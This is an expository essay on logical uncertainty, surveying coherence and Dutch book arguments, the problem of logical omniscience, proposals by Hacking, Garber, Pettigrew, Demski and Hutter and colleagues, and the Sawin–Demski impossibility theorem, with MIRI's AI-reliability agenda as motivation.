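# What makes reasoning under logical uncertainty reliable and trustworthy

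## What logical uncertainty is and why it needs its own criteria

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A mathematician who knows the axioms of arithmetic but cannot tell whether they imply the twin prime conjecture is logically uncertain. So is a programmer who has read every line of a program but cannot say what it will print. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have studied the subject since at least the mid-twentieth century because standard probability theory does not allow for it. More recently, it became a topic in AI safety, where researchers want to know which logically uncertain beliefs are trustworthy.

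*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces logical uncertainty with the example of a box. The box has one input chute and two output chutes, and an absurdly complicated Rube Goldberg machine inside it carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. An onlooker may be unsure where the ball will come out because she doesn't know which machine is in the box. Her uncertainty is logical if she has the machine's blueprints, which determine where the ball will come out, but the mechanism is too intricate for her to work out the answer.

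*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) draws the same distinction using a computer that runs a known algorithm. Someone might be unsure of its output because the input depended on a coin toss she did not see. That uncertainty is empirical, and she cannot resolve it by thinking alone. Or she might know the input but lack the time to work through the calculation, for example if the computer reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. She could resolve this logical uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything new. Most practical problems involve both kinds. Soares and Fallenstein point out that reasoning about the consequences of a plan, the effects of running some software or the implications of an observation always involves some logical uncertainty.

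Thought alone can change a belief. Suppose we ask whether a particular whole number close to 10^100 is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so 1/230 is a sensible starting probability. Checking the last digit shows that the number is odd, which raises the probability to 1/115. Adding up the digits shows that it is not divisible by 3, which raises the probability to about 1/77. The probability has tripled, although every fact behind the change was already implicit in the number. Mathematicians make similar but less precise updates. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which concerns pairs that differ by exactly 2, but they had no way to calculate by how much.

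### Sentences, proofs and programs

Most work on the subject replaces the box with sentences of formal logic. A sentence is a claim in a precisely defined symbolic language, such as "for every number x there is a prime larger than x". A theory is a set of axioms together with everything they imply. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The usual rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A sentence that has a proof is a theorem, and a theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. Finding a proof can be as hard as any problem in mathematics, even though checking a finished one is mechanical.

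Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Its language can describe any computer program. Soares and Fallenstein note that one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if the Rube Goldberg machine drops its ball into a given chute. If the machine ever finishes, Peano arithmetic can also prove what it did, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. Questions about what a known machine does can therefore be restated as questions about which sentences are theorems.

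Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's form, implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent (proves no contradiction), then it can neither prove nor refute some sentences. A complete theory contains either φ or its negation for every sentence φ. Infinitely many complete, consistent theories extend Peano arithmetic, and they differ in which of the undecided sentences they contain. One can think of each as a full account of how arithmetic might turn out, as far as the axioms allow.

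A function is computable if some program, with enough time and memory, returns the right value for every input. It is computable in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, a program that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10^30. Theorists therefore use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". *Logical Uncertainty*, a short LessWrong reference article, illustrates the gap between computable and feasible with the question of whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd. A short program computes the digit, but the known methods would need at least roughly a googol steps. Logic already determines the answer, but nobody will ever see it, and a probability of 1/2 seems exactly right.

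### Coherence, and the bets behind it

What would make a set of such probabilities a good one? The standard answer goes back to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. Imagine spreading a total weight of 1 over the complete, consistent theories. A reasoner's probabilities are coherent if some way of spreading the weight reproduces all of them at once, so that for every sentence φ

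P(φ) = the total weight of the theories that contain φ.

Gaifman and Snir (1982) describe the same construction in terms of worlds, where the probability of a sentence is the measure of the set of worlds in which it is true. If the reasoner accepts Peano arithmetic, only theories that extend it receive any weight.

The familiar laws of probability follow. Every theory in the collection contains every theorem, so theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0. Each theory contains exactly one of φ and not-φ, so P(φ) and P(not-φ) add up to 1. If the axioms prove "if φ then ψ", then every theory that contains φ also contains ψ, so P(φ) is at most P(ψ). This last law causes the trouble discussed below.

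The best-known argument for coherent probabilities is about bets, and comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, whose versions appeared in the 1930s. It treats P(φ) as the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If she prices both φ and not-φ at 60 cents, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not φ is true. She can also be made to lose money if φ implies ψ but she prices φ at 70 cents and ψ at 50. The bookmaker sells her a ticket on φ and buys one on ψ from her, which leaves her 20 cents down. If φ is true, so is ψ, and she has to pay out on ψ the dollar she collects on φ. If φ is false, she collects nothing, and she owes the bookmaker a dollar if ψ is true.

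A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities, that together guarantee her a loss. Coherent probabilities rule it out. If P comes from weights on complete theories, any bet at her prices has an average payoff of zero under those weights. So does any finite bundle of such bets, and a bundle that averages zero cannot lose in every theory. The argument applies even if no one places the bets, because their purpose is to show that incoherent prices contradict one another.

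### Why coherence demands logical omniscience

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a digit of π. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose it is true. Then a finite calculation establishes it, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation as a proof, so φ is a theorem. A theorem follows from any premise, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is a theorem too. By the law about implication, P(φ) must be at least as great as P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain that the digit is 7. If the digit is not 7, then not-φ is a theorem, and she must give φ probability 0. Either way, she cannot give φ probability 1/10, as almost anyone who had not done the calculation would.

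The argument applies to every sentence that the axioms can settle, including the one about the box, and it applies before the reasoner has done any thinking. Coherence thus requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Oddly, this allows a coherent reasoner to be 40% confident about a sentence that her axioms can never settle, but not about a digit of π that a laptop could compute in a second.

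No program can compute coherent probabilities for the sentences of Peano arithmetic. Such a program would output numbers near 1 for theorems and near 0 for refutable sentences, so rounding its outputs would separate the two groups. A classic result of computability theory shows that no program can do this.

The difficulty also affects reasoning about the physical world. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis. According to the LessWrong article, one cannot evaluate this probability without knowing what the hypothesis implies. A physicist who has written down a new theory but not yet derived its predictions cannot apply the rule.

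The Dutch book argument also looks more questionable under logical uncertainty. The philosopher Ellery Eells remarked in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Suppose the reasoner sells tickets for ten cents each that pay a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy one and collect the dollar. Her loss counts as guaranteed because no consistent theory makes the digit anything else. Yet her price was sensible for someone who had not done the calculation, and she loses because the bookmaker has spent more time computing.

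Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Good held that whatever the evidence logically implies is certain on that evidence, a principle that covers even implications nobody has yet drawn. In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. That same year, Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* took up Savage's case of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed weaker versions of coherence and of the ban on Dutch books.

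Some philosophers defend omniscience as an ideal, on the ground that a perfectly rational being would see every implication, and that falling short of perfection is no objection to the standard. This is a fair defence, but the ideal gives poor guidance to anyone who falls short of it. Suppose two people have not computed the digit, and one is 10% confident that it is a 7 while the other is 99% confident for no reason. Both are incoherent. If we rank them by how close they come to the omniscient answer, the second person ranks higher whenever the digit happens to be a 7, which rewards a lucky guess. A limited reasoner needs a standard that she can apply before she knows the answer.

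A natural repair is to enforce the law about implication only once someone has proved the implication. Hacking's proposal and several later ones take this approach. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, it doesn't solve the original problem of which probabilities to assign before someone finds a proof.

### "Reliable and trustworthy"

Soares and Fallenstein took up the problem with future AI systems in mind, especially systems that might design their own successors. They think almost all of a smarter-than-human system's reasoning will be logically uncertain, so building a highly reliable one requires ensuring that this reasoning is "reliable and trustworthy". They put the phrase in quotation marks and do not define it. They write that a better theory of logical uncertainty would show more fully what it means.

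They want a definition, rather than just tests of systems, because of a general view about safety. They ask for a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve, and then for an explanation of why the practical system should be expected to solve it. Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea in 1950, when he described chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. Searching the whole tree is infeasible, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut. For logically uncertain reasoning, nobody had an equivalent of the tree, or even an agreed equivalent of checkmate. In MIRI's *New report*, the 2015 announcement of a follow-up paper, the same two researchers write that no satisfactory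 theory yet exists. More recently, *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the search for frameworks that support sound reasoning without logical omniscience among its example problems.

Reliability and trustworthiness are different properties. A reasoner's beliefs are reliable if they match the facts in the way a stated condition requires. A reasoner is trustworthy if someone, possibly the reasoner itself, has good grounds to rely on it.

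Reasoning can be reliable without being trustworthy. Timothy Williamson discusses a case, invented by Colin Radford in 1966, in which a man taking an exam on English history thinks he is guessing but answers correctly because he once had lessons that he has completely forgotten. Williamson adds that the story can be filled in so that, on the man's own evidence, it is extremely improbable that he ever had the lessons. Philosophers dispute whether the man knows the answers. His answers are still reliable, but neither he nor a stranger in the exam hall has any grounds to depend on them. A teacher who found the old class register would have such grounds, so the same reasoner can be trustworthy to one person and not to another.

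The opposite case is easy to construct in mathematics. Suppose a rule classifies an odd number n > 1 as prime if n divides 2^(n−1) − 1. The rule is right for all 169 odd numbers from 3 to 339, so someone who had checked them would have ordinary inductive grounds for trusting it. But it fails at the next odd number, 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 341 divides 2^10 − 1 = 1023, it also divides 2^340 − 1, and the rule classifies it as prime. Whether the rule is reliable depends on the condition chosen. It makes infinitely many mistakes, but their share among the numbers it classifies as prime shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow, which is reliable enough for some purposes. Anyone who calls a reasoner reliable should therefore say which condition they mean.

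### From desiderata to criteria

Researchers have mostly begun with desiderata, informal demands that good reasoning ought to meet. Garrabrant and colleagues, who collect seventeen of them, say that people list desiderata because nobody is sure what would count as a solution. One desideratum is that a claim's probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true, if nothing else bears on the claim. This is plausible and gives 1/10 for the digit of π, but it leaves open which claims count as similar. For the number near 10^100, the rate could be 1 in 230, 1 in 115 or 1 in 77, depending on that choice. Good had already separated the axioms and rules of his theory, which he could state exactly, from what he called suggestions, such as the advice to hold one's probability judgments honestly. He thought the suggestions could not be made as precise.

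A criterion is a formal condition that a sequence of beliefs either meets or fails. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that a reasoner assigns to the sentence φ after n days of thinking. One very simple criterion is that, as n grows, Pₙ(φ) must approach 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if φ is refutable. The claim that a particular reasoner meets this criterion is mathematical, so someone can prove or refute it. A proof would give outsiders a kind of reason to trust the reasoner that a record of past successes cannot.

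A criterion can be exact and still be impossible for any program to meet. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter and colleagues, 2012) formalizes a list of desirable properties and defines a probability distribution that satisfies them. A year later, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this distribution has no computable approximation. No program can be fully coherent on every day, either. Such criteria can at most serve as ideals for a reasoner that has to run on a computer.

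The simple criterion above has the opposite defect, because a program needs hardly any intelligence to meet it. The program can search through all possible proofs, assign 1/2 to every sentence it has not yet settled, and switch to 1 or 0 when it finds a proof or refutation. Much worse reasoners also meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine one that assigns 100% to the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7, and also 100% to the claim that it outputs 1. The reasoner corrects itself only once it has run the program. The two claims obviously can't both be true, even before anyone knows whether either is, but the criterion doesn't require a reasoner to recognize this.

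The hardest requirement for a criterion is that it apply while the answer is still unknown, which is the only time anybody needs a probability. Suppose a reasoner is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9. The digit is too hard to compute, so nobody can check the guess, and it has about a one in ten chance of being right anyway. But the belief is already unreasonable, because the reasoner has worked out so little about that digit and only about a tenth of the digits it can compute are 9s.

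## Coherence, open-mindedness and generalisation, and why they conflict

No program can be coherent every day, so researchers have looked for weaker forms of coherence that a limited reasoner can meet. One is coherence in the long run. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write P∞(φ) for the value that Pₙ(φ) approaches as the days pass. Beliefs are coherent in the limit if every sentence has such a value and a single probability distribution over the complete, consistent theories reproduces all the values. The reasoner may contradict itself on any given day, as long as each contradiction eventually disappears.

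Coherence rules out some bad reasoners, including the proof-searching program described earlier, which gives probability 1/2 forever to any sentence that the axioms leave open. Suppose the axioms are consistent with every combination of truth values for φ and ψ. The program then gives 1/2 to each of "both are true", "only φ is true", "only ψ is true" and "neither is true". Exactly one of these is true, so coherent probabilities would add up to 1, but the program's add up to 2.

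### Coherence in the limit and coherence today

Limit coherence still allows a reasoner to be certain of two incompatible claims about a program's output, such as prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1, until it has run the program. The reasoner's limiting values are coherent because the period of contradiction, however long, does not affect them.

The reasoner can lose money during that period. It will pay $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if prg(7) = 0, and another $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if prg(7) = 1. At most one ticket pays, so the reasoner loses at least $1. The bookmaker selling these tickets only has to know that a run of a program has one output, whereas Eells's bookmaker had to compute a digit of π to profit.

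The reasoner can lose money even if no one offers it bets. Suppose the output of prg(7) determines which of two warehouses will receive a delivery tonight. A crew costs $900 to hire and saves $1,000 if the delivery comes to its warehouse. The reasoner is certain of both outputs, so it hires both crews, spends $1,800 and saves at most $1,000. Someone who gave each output a 50% probability would value each crew at $500 and hire neither.

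A reasoner that is coherent in the limit also need not improve with practice. Suppose prg takes 2ⁿ days to run on input n, and the delivery on day n depends on prg(n). The run is never finished by day n, so the reasoner can hire both crews every day, forever, and still be coherent in the limit. It eventually corrects its belief about each input, but long after making the decision that depended on it.

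Approximate coherence closes this gap by judging the reasoner on day n by its beliefs about the nth question. One way to make it exact uses two lists of sentences, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, …, that a polynomial-time program can write out. If the axioms rule out φₙ and ψₙ both being true, for every n, then

Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) ≤ 1 + εₙ,

where the error εₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. The warehouse reasoner fails, because its two probabilities add up to 2 every day. The restriction to easily written lists matters. Without it, φₙ could be any refutable sentence at all and ψₙ could be "1 + 1 = 2". The reasoner would then have to put refutable sentences near 0 before finding any refutation, which is logical omniscience again.

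Approximate coherence has two weaknesses. It puts no limit on how long the error takes to shrink, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about how well a method does if its errors vanish slowly. It also requires only that probabilities be consistent with each other. Suppose that prg has printed 0 on each of the thousand inputs tried so far. A reasoner that assigns 99% probability to a 1 next time and 1% to a 0 is as coherent as one that has noticed the pattern.

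### Binding people only by what they know

Philosophers have mostly relaxed coherence differently, by tying it to what a person knows. In Hacking's 1967 proposal, a state of affairs is possible for a person as long as she does not know it to be false, even if logic excludes it. Her probabilities have to be coherent only over what is possible for her. Hacking also held that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, but fail to know B because she has never put the two together.

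Hacking's version fits real mathematicians better than the standard theory does. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski borrows an example from Gaifman about Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Frank Nelson Cole showed in 1903 that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, his mistake implies that 0 = 1. Under the standard theory, it is therefore as bad as believing an outright contradiction. Under Hacking's version, it is not a fault, since Mersenne did not know the factors.

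Hacking's version is too permissive. A person who has not noticed that prg(7) can't be both 0 and 1 can be certain of both without breaking a rule. Once she notices, her two probabilities must add up to at most 1, but any values that meet this condition are allowed. Taken alone, the rule is easiest to satisfy by never drawing inferences. Gaifman's later proposal, which Demski summarizes, has a related problem. It defines probabilities over a finite set of statements and enforces only those deductions whose every step lies in the set. Whether Mersenne's beliefs satisfy it therefore depends on whether somebody included the relevant multiplication in the set.

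In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed treating implications as things a person can learn, like the result of an experiment. He was responding to the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains the shift, physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But the shift was already known, so its probability was 1, and under Bayes' theorem, conditioning on evidence with probability 1 changes no other probabilities. Garber answered that Einstein had learned something new, that his theory implied the shift.

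Garber adds a new sentence "A ⊢ B" to the language for each pair A and B, to be read as "A implies B", and lets it have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a physicist gives a new theory 10%. She thinks it has a 50% chance of implying the shift if it is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. When she finds the derivation, Bayes' theorem raises the theory's probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or about 36%. One rule connects the new sentences to their intended meaning:

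P(A and B and "A ⊢ B") = P(A and "A ⊢ B").

In words, she must be certain of B once she accepts both A and "A ⊢ B".

That rule barely constrains what "A ⊢ B" means. It also holds if "A ⊢ B" means only "A is false or B is true", which can be true by accident. The formalism therefore can't distinguish discovering a theorem from discovering a coincidence. It still requires omniscience about "and", "or" and "not". A person must recognize every sentence that is true purely because of how these words combine its parts, and all known general methods for doing so can take exponentially many steps. Finally, the formalism doesn't determine the 50% and 10% in the example. Garber shows that learning an implication can raise a theory's probability, but not that it must or by how much.

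Richard Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) develops Hacking's idea into a fuller theory. In Pettigrew's version, a person's possible worlds are the ways of marking her sentences true or false that she has not yet ruled out by reasoning. Her probabilities should be a weighted average over these worlds. When she learns a logical fact, she drops the worlds that conflict with it and rescales the remaining weights. For the two claims about prg(7), she starts with four worlds, including one in which both claims are true. If each world has weight 1/4 and she notices that the claims exclude each other, she drops that world and gives the other three weight 1/3 each. Pettigrew also gives an account of when logical ignorance is irrational, and he still requires omniscience of ideal agents with unlimited computation and memory.

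The theory depends on sensible starting weights but does not supply them. It allows a reasoner to put either 99% or 10% on a remote digit of π being a 7. A reasoner that is certain of both outputs has a worse problem, because all its weight is on the world it must now rule out, leaving none to rescale.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a more general complaint about this literature, which is that many authors only describe the surface pattern of what people believe. A chess player may know how every piece on the board can move and still not see the checkmate until someone walks him through it, because he has not put the information into a usable form. Schwarz argues that explaining this requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information. His point applies well to Hacking and Pettigrew, whose theories take the list of ruled-out possibilities as given. A designer of a reasoning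 system has to specify which inferences it will draw and when. Paul Christiano attempted this in a 2014 report for MIRI, which proposes a tractable algorithm that relaxes logical consistency while trying to keep useful inferences and correct updating on evidence.

### Open-mindedness

The reasoner with nothing left to rescale shows why certainty is dangerous in the absence of a proof. Non-dogmatism forbids it in the long run:

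- if the axioms do not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1;
- if the axioms do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

The condition concerns limiting values, so a reasoner may temporarily assign probability 0 or 1 if it has some way to revise that later. Bayes' theorem doesn't provide one, because it multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Suppose a reasoner that updates this way gives probability 0 to the existence of an odd perfect number, an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists. No partial result could make this reasoner reconsider, and it would bet a billion dollars against one cent that there are none.

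Jeremy Hahn, writing after a MIRI workshop, includes a numerical floor in his conditions for a good prior (the probabilities a reasoner starts with), because a positive probability can still be too small to be useful. Unless coherence forces the value 0, a sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2^(−ℓ). For example, a 20-bit sentence would have a probability of at least about one in a million.

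A reasoner can be non-dogmatic about single sentences without being open-minded about whole theories. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it includes a separate axiom of induction for every property that its language can express. Suppose a reasoner is 99.9% confident of each axiom and treats them as independent. It gives the first 10,000 axioms together a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and that probability approaches zero as more axioms are added. The reasoner therefore gives the whole theory probability zero, and no finite amount of evidence can change that.

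Uniform non-dogmatism excludes this. It requires that if a program can list the axioms A₁, A₂, A₃, … of a consistent theory, there is a number c > 0 such that the probability of "A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ" stays above c for every n. A single sentence is a theory with one axiom, so the uniform version implies the plain one. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with the first formal statement of the uniform version they know of, though they think Savage and Hacking already assumed it in asking for reasoners that could handle arbitrary claims about arithmetic.

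### Learning a universal claim from its instances

An open-minded reasoner should also be able to generalize. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18, and most mathematicians believe it, largely because of these checks and related heuristic arguments. The conjecture is a Π₁ sentence, meaning that it has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a finite calculation can settle ψ(x) for any particular x.

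Laplace's rule of succession shows how a method can learn to predict the next instance and still fail to generalise. After n confirmed instances and no exceptions, the rule gives the next instance a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.9999% after a million confirmations. But the probability that the next billion instances all hold is then only about 0.1%, and the probability of the universal claim stays at 0 however many instances are confirmed.

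Gaifman inductivity requires more. As the reasoner confirms one instance after another, its probability for the universal claim should approach 1. The definition of conditional probability shows what this takes. Given the instances up to n, the probability of the universal claim is

P(for every x, ψ(x)) / P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

The denominator falls as n grows, because each further instance adds a way for the conjunction to fail. Gaifman's condition requires it to fall exactly to the numerator. If the numerator is 0.2, the ratio rises to 1 when the denominator falls to 0.2, but if the denominator stops at 0.4, the reasoner's confidence never exceeds 50%, even after it has seen every instance.

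In the second case, the missing 0.2 goes to theories that contain every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … along with the sentence "some x lacks ψ". These theories are consistent because a proof can use only finitely many instances, and finitely many instances cannot rule out an exception further on. One can picture the exception as an extra number larger than all the ordinary ones, with no numeral to name it.

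Laplace's rule satisfies Gaifman's condition only trivially, because both sides equal 0. A reasoner therefore also needs some open-mindedness to learn universal claims, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves that Gaifman's condition and a suitable form of non-dogmatism together allow learning in the limit. The paper also reports the objection to such infinite conditions that real experience is always finite. It replies that these results are usually easier to get first and can guide the search for priors that behave well on finite evidence. That seems fair, but Gaifman's condition alone guarantees nothing about a reasoner that has checked 4 × 10^18 cases and will never check them all.

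### Building a prior from random theories

Demski's prior comes from a procedure that writes down a theory at random. A simple grammar generates sentences symbol by symbol, choosing each symbol with some fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often. The procedure draws sentences forever, keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. If it has kept "p or q" and "not p", it discards "not q" every time, and eventually draws q and keeps it. The prior probability of φ is the chance that the procedure ever keeps φ.

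The resulting probabilities are coherent because each list grows into a complete, consistent theory. The procedure never keeps a refutable sentence. A theorem can't contradict a consistent list, so the procedure adds it when it reaches it. If A is in the list and A implies B, nothing that rules out B can enter, so B must eventually enter too. For any sentence φ, either φ or not-φ is always compatible with the list, so one of them eventually enters.

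The prior is also non-dogmatic, because any consistent sentence could be drawn first, when there is nothing for it to contradict. The same holds for a whole theory such as Peano arithmetic, because Stephen Kleene showed that a single sentence with extra symbols can imply all of the theory's infinitely many axioms, and Demski's language has an unlimited supply of spare symbols.

No program can carry out the procedure exactly, since it would have to recognize every contradiction. Demski approximates it by repeated sampling. A program draws sentences until φ or not-φ comes up, and after each draw it searches for a contradiction for a limited time. If it finds one, it removes the last sentence and continues. It records whether the sample ended with φ or not-φ, raises the time limit slightly, and starts again. As the time limit rises, undetected contradictions become rarer, and the fraction of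 samples that contain φ approaches the true prior probability.

An attractive side effect of the approximation is that the program treats a universal claim like any other open question when its proof is too long to find in the time allowed. The claim's probability will tend to rise as confirmed instances accumulate, though Demski notes that making this precise would take further assumptions. A coherent reasoner cannot gain confidence this way, since it would already be certain of the claim.

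In the limit, however, the prior is not Gaifman inductive. The random procedure can keep "some x lacks ψ" and then keep every instance of ψ without contradiction. Demski admits that the probability of a universal claim therefore need not go to 1, which he says fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases.

Sam Eisenstat later proposed a variant that checks only for contradictions involving "and", "or" and "not". A program can always detect such contradictions in a finite list of sentences. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, the variant converges to a coherent distribution and resists manipulation by someone who selects which proofs to show it.

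### Building a prior from worlds without nameless objects

The other prior, from *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, is Gaifman inductive. It satisfies only a weaker form of non-dogmatism, because the full form contradicts Gaifman's condition. For example, let ψ(x) be "x does not encode a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic", which a computer can check for any x. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves every instance of ψ(x), so Gaifman's condition requires certainty that ψ(x) holds for every x. But that universal sentence expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so non-dogmatism forbids certainty about it.

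Hutter and colleagues respond by weakening non-dogmatism. They require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some world where every false universal claim has a counterexample that the language can name. This excludes theories in which a universal claim holds for every named case but fails for one that has no name.

One can then build a suitable prior by listing the sentences that are true in at least one such world. For the ith sentence, one picks a world in which it is true and gives that world weight 2^(−i). The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true, so the ith sentence on the list has probability at least 2^(−i), which is above 0. If a universal claim is false in one of the chosen worlds, it has a named exception there, and the reasoner rules out that world when it checks the exception. After enough confirmed instances,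 nearly all the remaining weight belongs to worlds in which the claim is true.

In arithmetic, a reasoner that uses this prior and accepts the usual axioms must be certain of every truth, including those the axioms can't settle. Ordinary coherence requires certainty only of what the axioms prove. The axioms make the reasoner certain of every correct calculation. If a universal claim about calculations is true, all its instances have probability 1, so the full Gaifman condition gives the claim probability 1 too. False universal claims get probability 0. The same argument then applies to sentences with two layers of "for every" and "there is", then three, and so on.

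Neither prior handles statistical evidence well, because neither can be relied on to apply a known frequency to a single case. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* gives an example in which a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. We pick a number in that range by an arbitrary formula, such as the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. The probability that it has Q should be 0.9, but Demski's prior gives roughly 0.5. Its random procedure is about as likely to draw the claim that this number has Q as the claim that it doesn't, and neither claim contradicts the 90% figure, which allows 10^99 exceptions. Hahn finds that both priors fail this test, although both are open-minded and one generalizes perfectly from instances to laws.

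### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Hutter and colleagues gave up only a little open-mindedness to get Gaifman inductivity. This property conflicts more seriously with computability. Sawin and Demski proved at a workshop in July 2013 that a computable reasoner that comes to believe every true universal claim must go badly wrong about slightly more complex sentences, called Π₂ sentences. These have the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where a finite calculation can again settle ψ(x, y) for any particular x and y. The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

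The abstract that MIRI published with their report refers to "some plausible coherence properties", and a very small amount of coherence is enough. Suppose that a program computes a fraction Pₙ(φ) for each sentence φ and each day n, and that these approach a limit P(φ). Assume also that:

- if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ 1;
- P(φ) = 1 for every true Π₁ sentence φ.

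Then, for every positive number ε, however small, some true Π₂ sentence has a limiting probability below ε.

The proof uses a sentence about the reasoner's own beliefs. The version sketched here yields a single true sentence whose limiting probability is 0.

1. Gödel showed how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. Use his method to write a sentence σ that is true if and only if, for every positive whole number k, there is a day n after day k on which Pₙ(σ) < 1/k. A program computes Pₙ(σ), so σ is a Π₂ sentence.
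2. Suppose σ is false. Then for some number K, the reasoner's probability for σ is at least 1/K on every day after day K. Its limit P(σ) must also be at least 1/K.
3. Let τ be the sentence "on every day after day K, Pₙ(σ) is at least 1/K". This is a true Π₁ sentence, so P(τ) = 1.
4. The axioms prove that τ and σ can't both be true, because τ describes exactly the situation in which σ fails. So P(σ) ≤ 1 − P(τ) = 0, which contradicts step 2.
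5. Therefore σ is true. The reasoner's probability for it falls below 1/k on some day after day k, for every k. Since the probability converges, its limit is 0.

The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. This violates even the weaker non-dogmatism condition of Hutter and colleagues, which forbids assigning probability zero to any truth of arithmetic. That is why their prior has no computable approximation.

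Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a computable reasoner whose limiting beliefs are fully coherent cannot be Gaifman inductive, even if we tolerate a few false certainties of this kind. Another self-referential sentence, ρ, shows why. Let A be the first day after which the reasoner's probability for ρ never rises above 60%, and B the first day after which it never falls below 40%. At least one of these days exists, since the probability converges. Let ρ state that A exists and comes no later than B.

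If ρ is true, then so is the universal claim that its probability stays at or below 60% after day A. This claim, together with finitely many checks of the earlier days, proves ρ. A coherent reasoner that believes all true universal claims must therefore give ρ probability 1, which contradicts the 60% bound. If ρ is false, a similar universal claim about day B refutes it, so the reasoner must give ρ probability 0, even though its probability stays at or above 40%.

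Requiring only near-certainty instead of certainty does not help much. With the two thresholds moved close to 50%, the argument shows that any computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit must leave some true universal claim below 51% probability forever, even though it can verify each instance.

### What to give up

Hutter and colleagues give up computability to get a distribution that meets all their requirements, which practical agents could then try to approximate. For arithmetic, the theorem makes this plan much less appealing, because no computable sequence of beliefs converges on every sentence to the probability their prior assigns. An ideal can be useful even if no program attains it, as the full game tree is in chess, but a chess program with more time can get closer to the tree's evaluation of any position.

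Demski keeps computability, coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism, and gives up Gaifman inductivity. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same choice for their logical inductors. This looks like the better choice for a reasoner that has to run on a computer. A non-dogmatic reasoner stays uncertain about claims its axioms neither prove nor refute, whereas Gaifman inductivity would require it to become certain of every true universal claim, including those its axioms cannot settle. It can still grow more confident in a universal claim as it confirms more instances, and it can become certain if it finds a proof.

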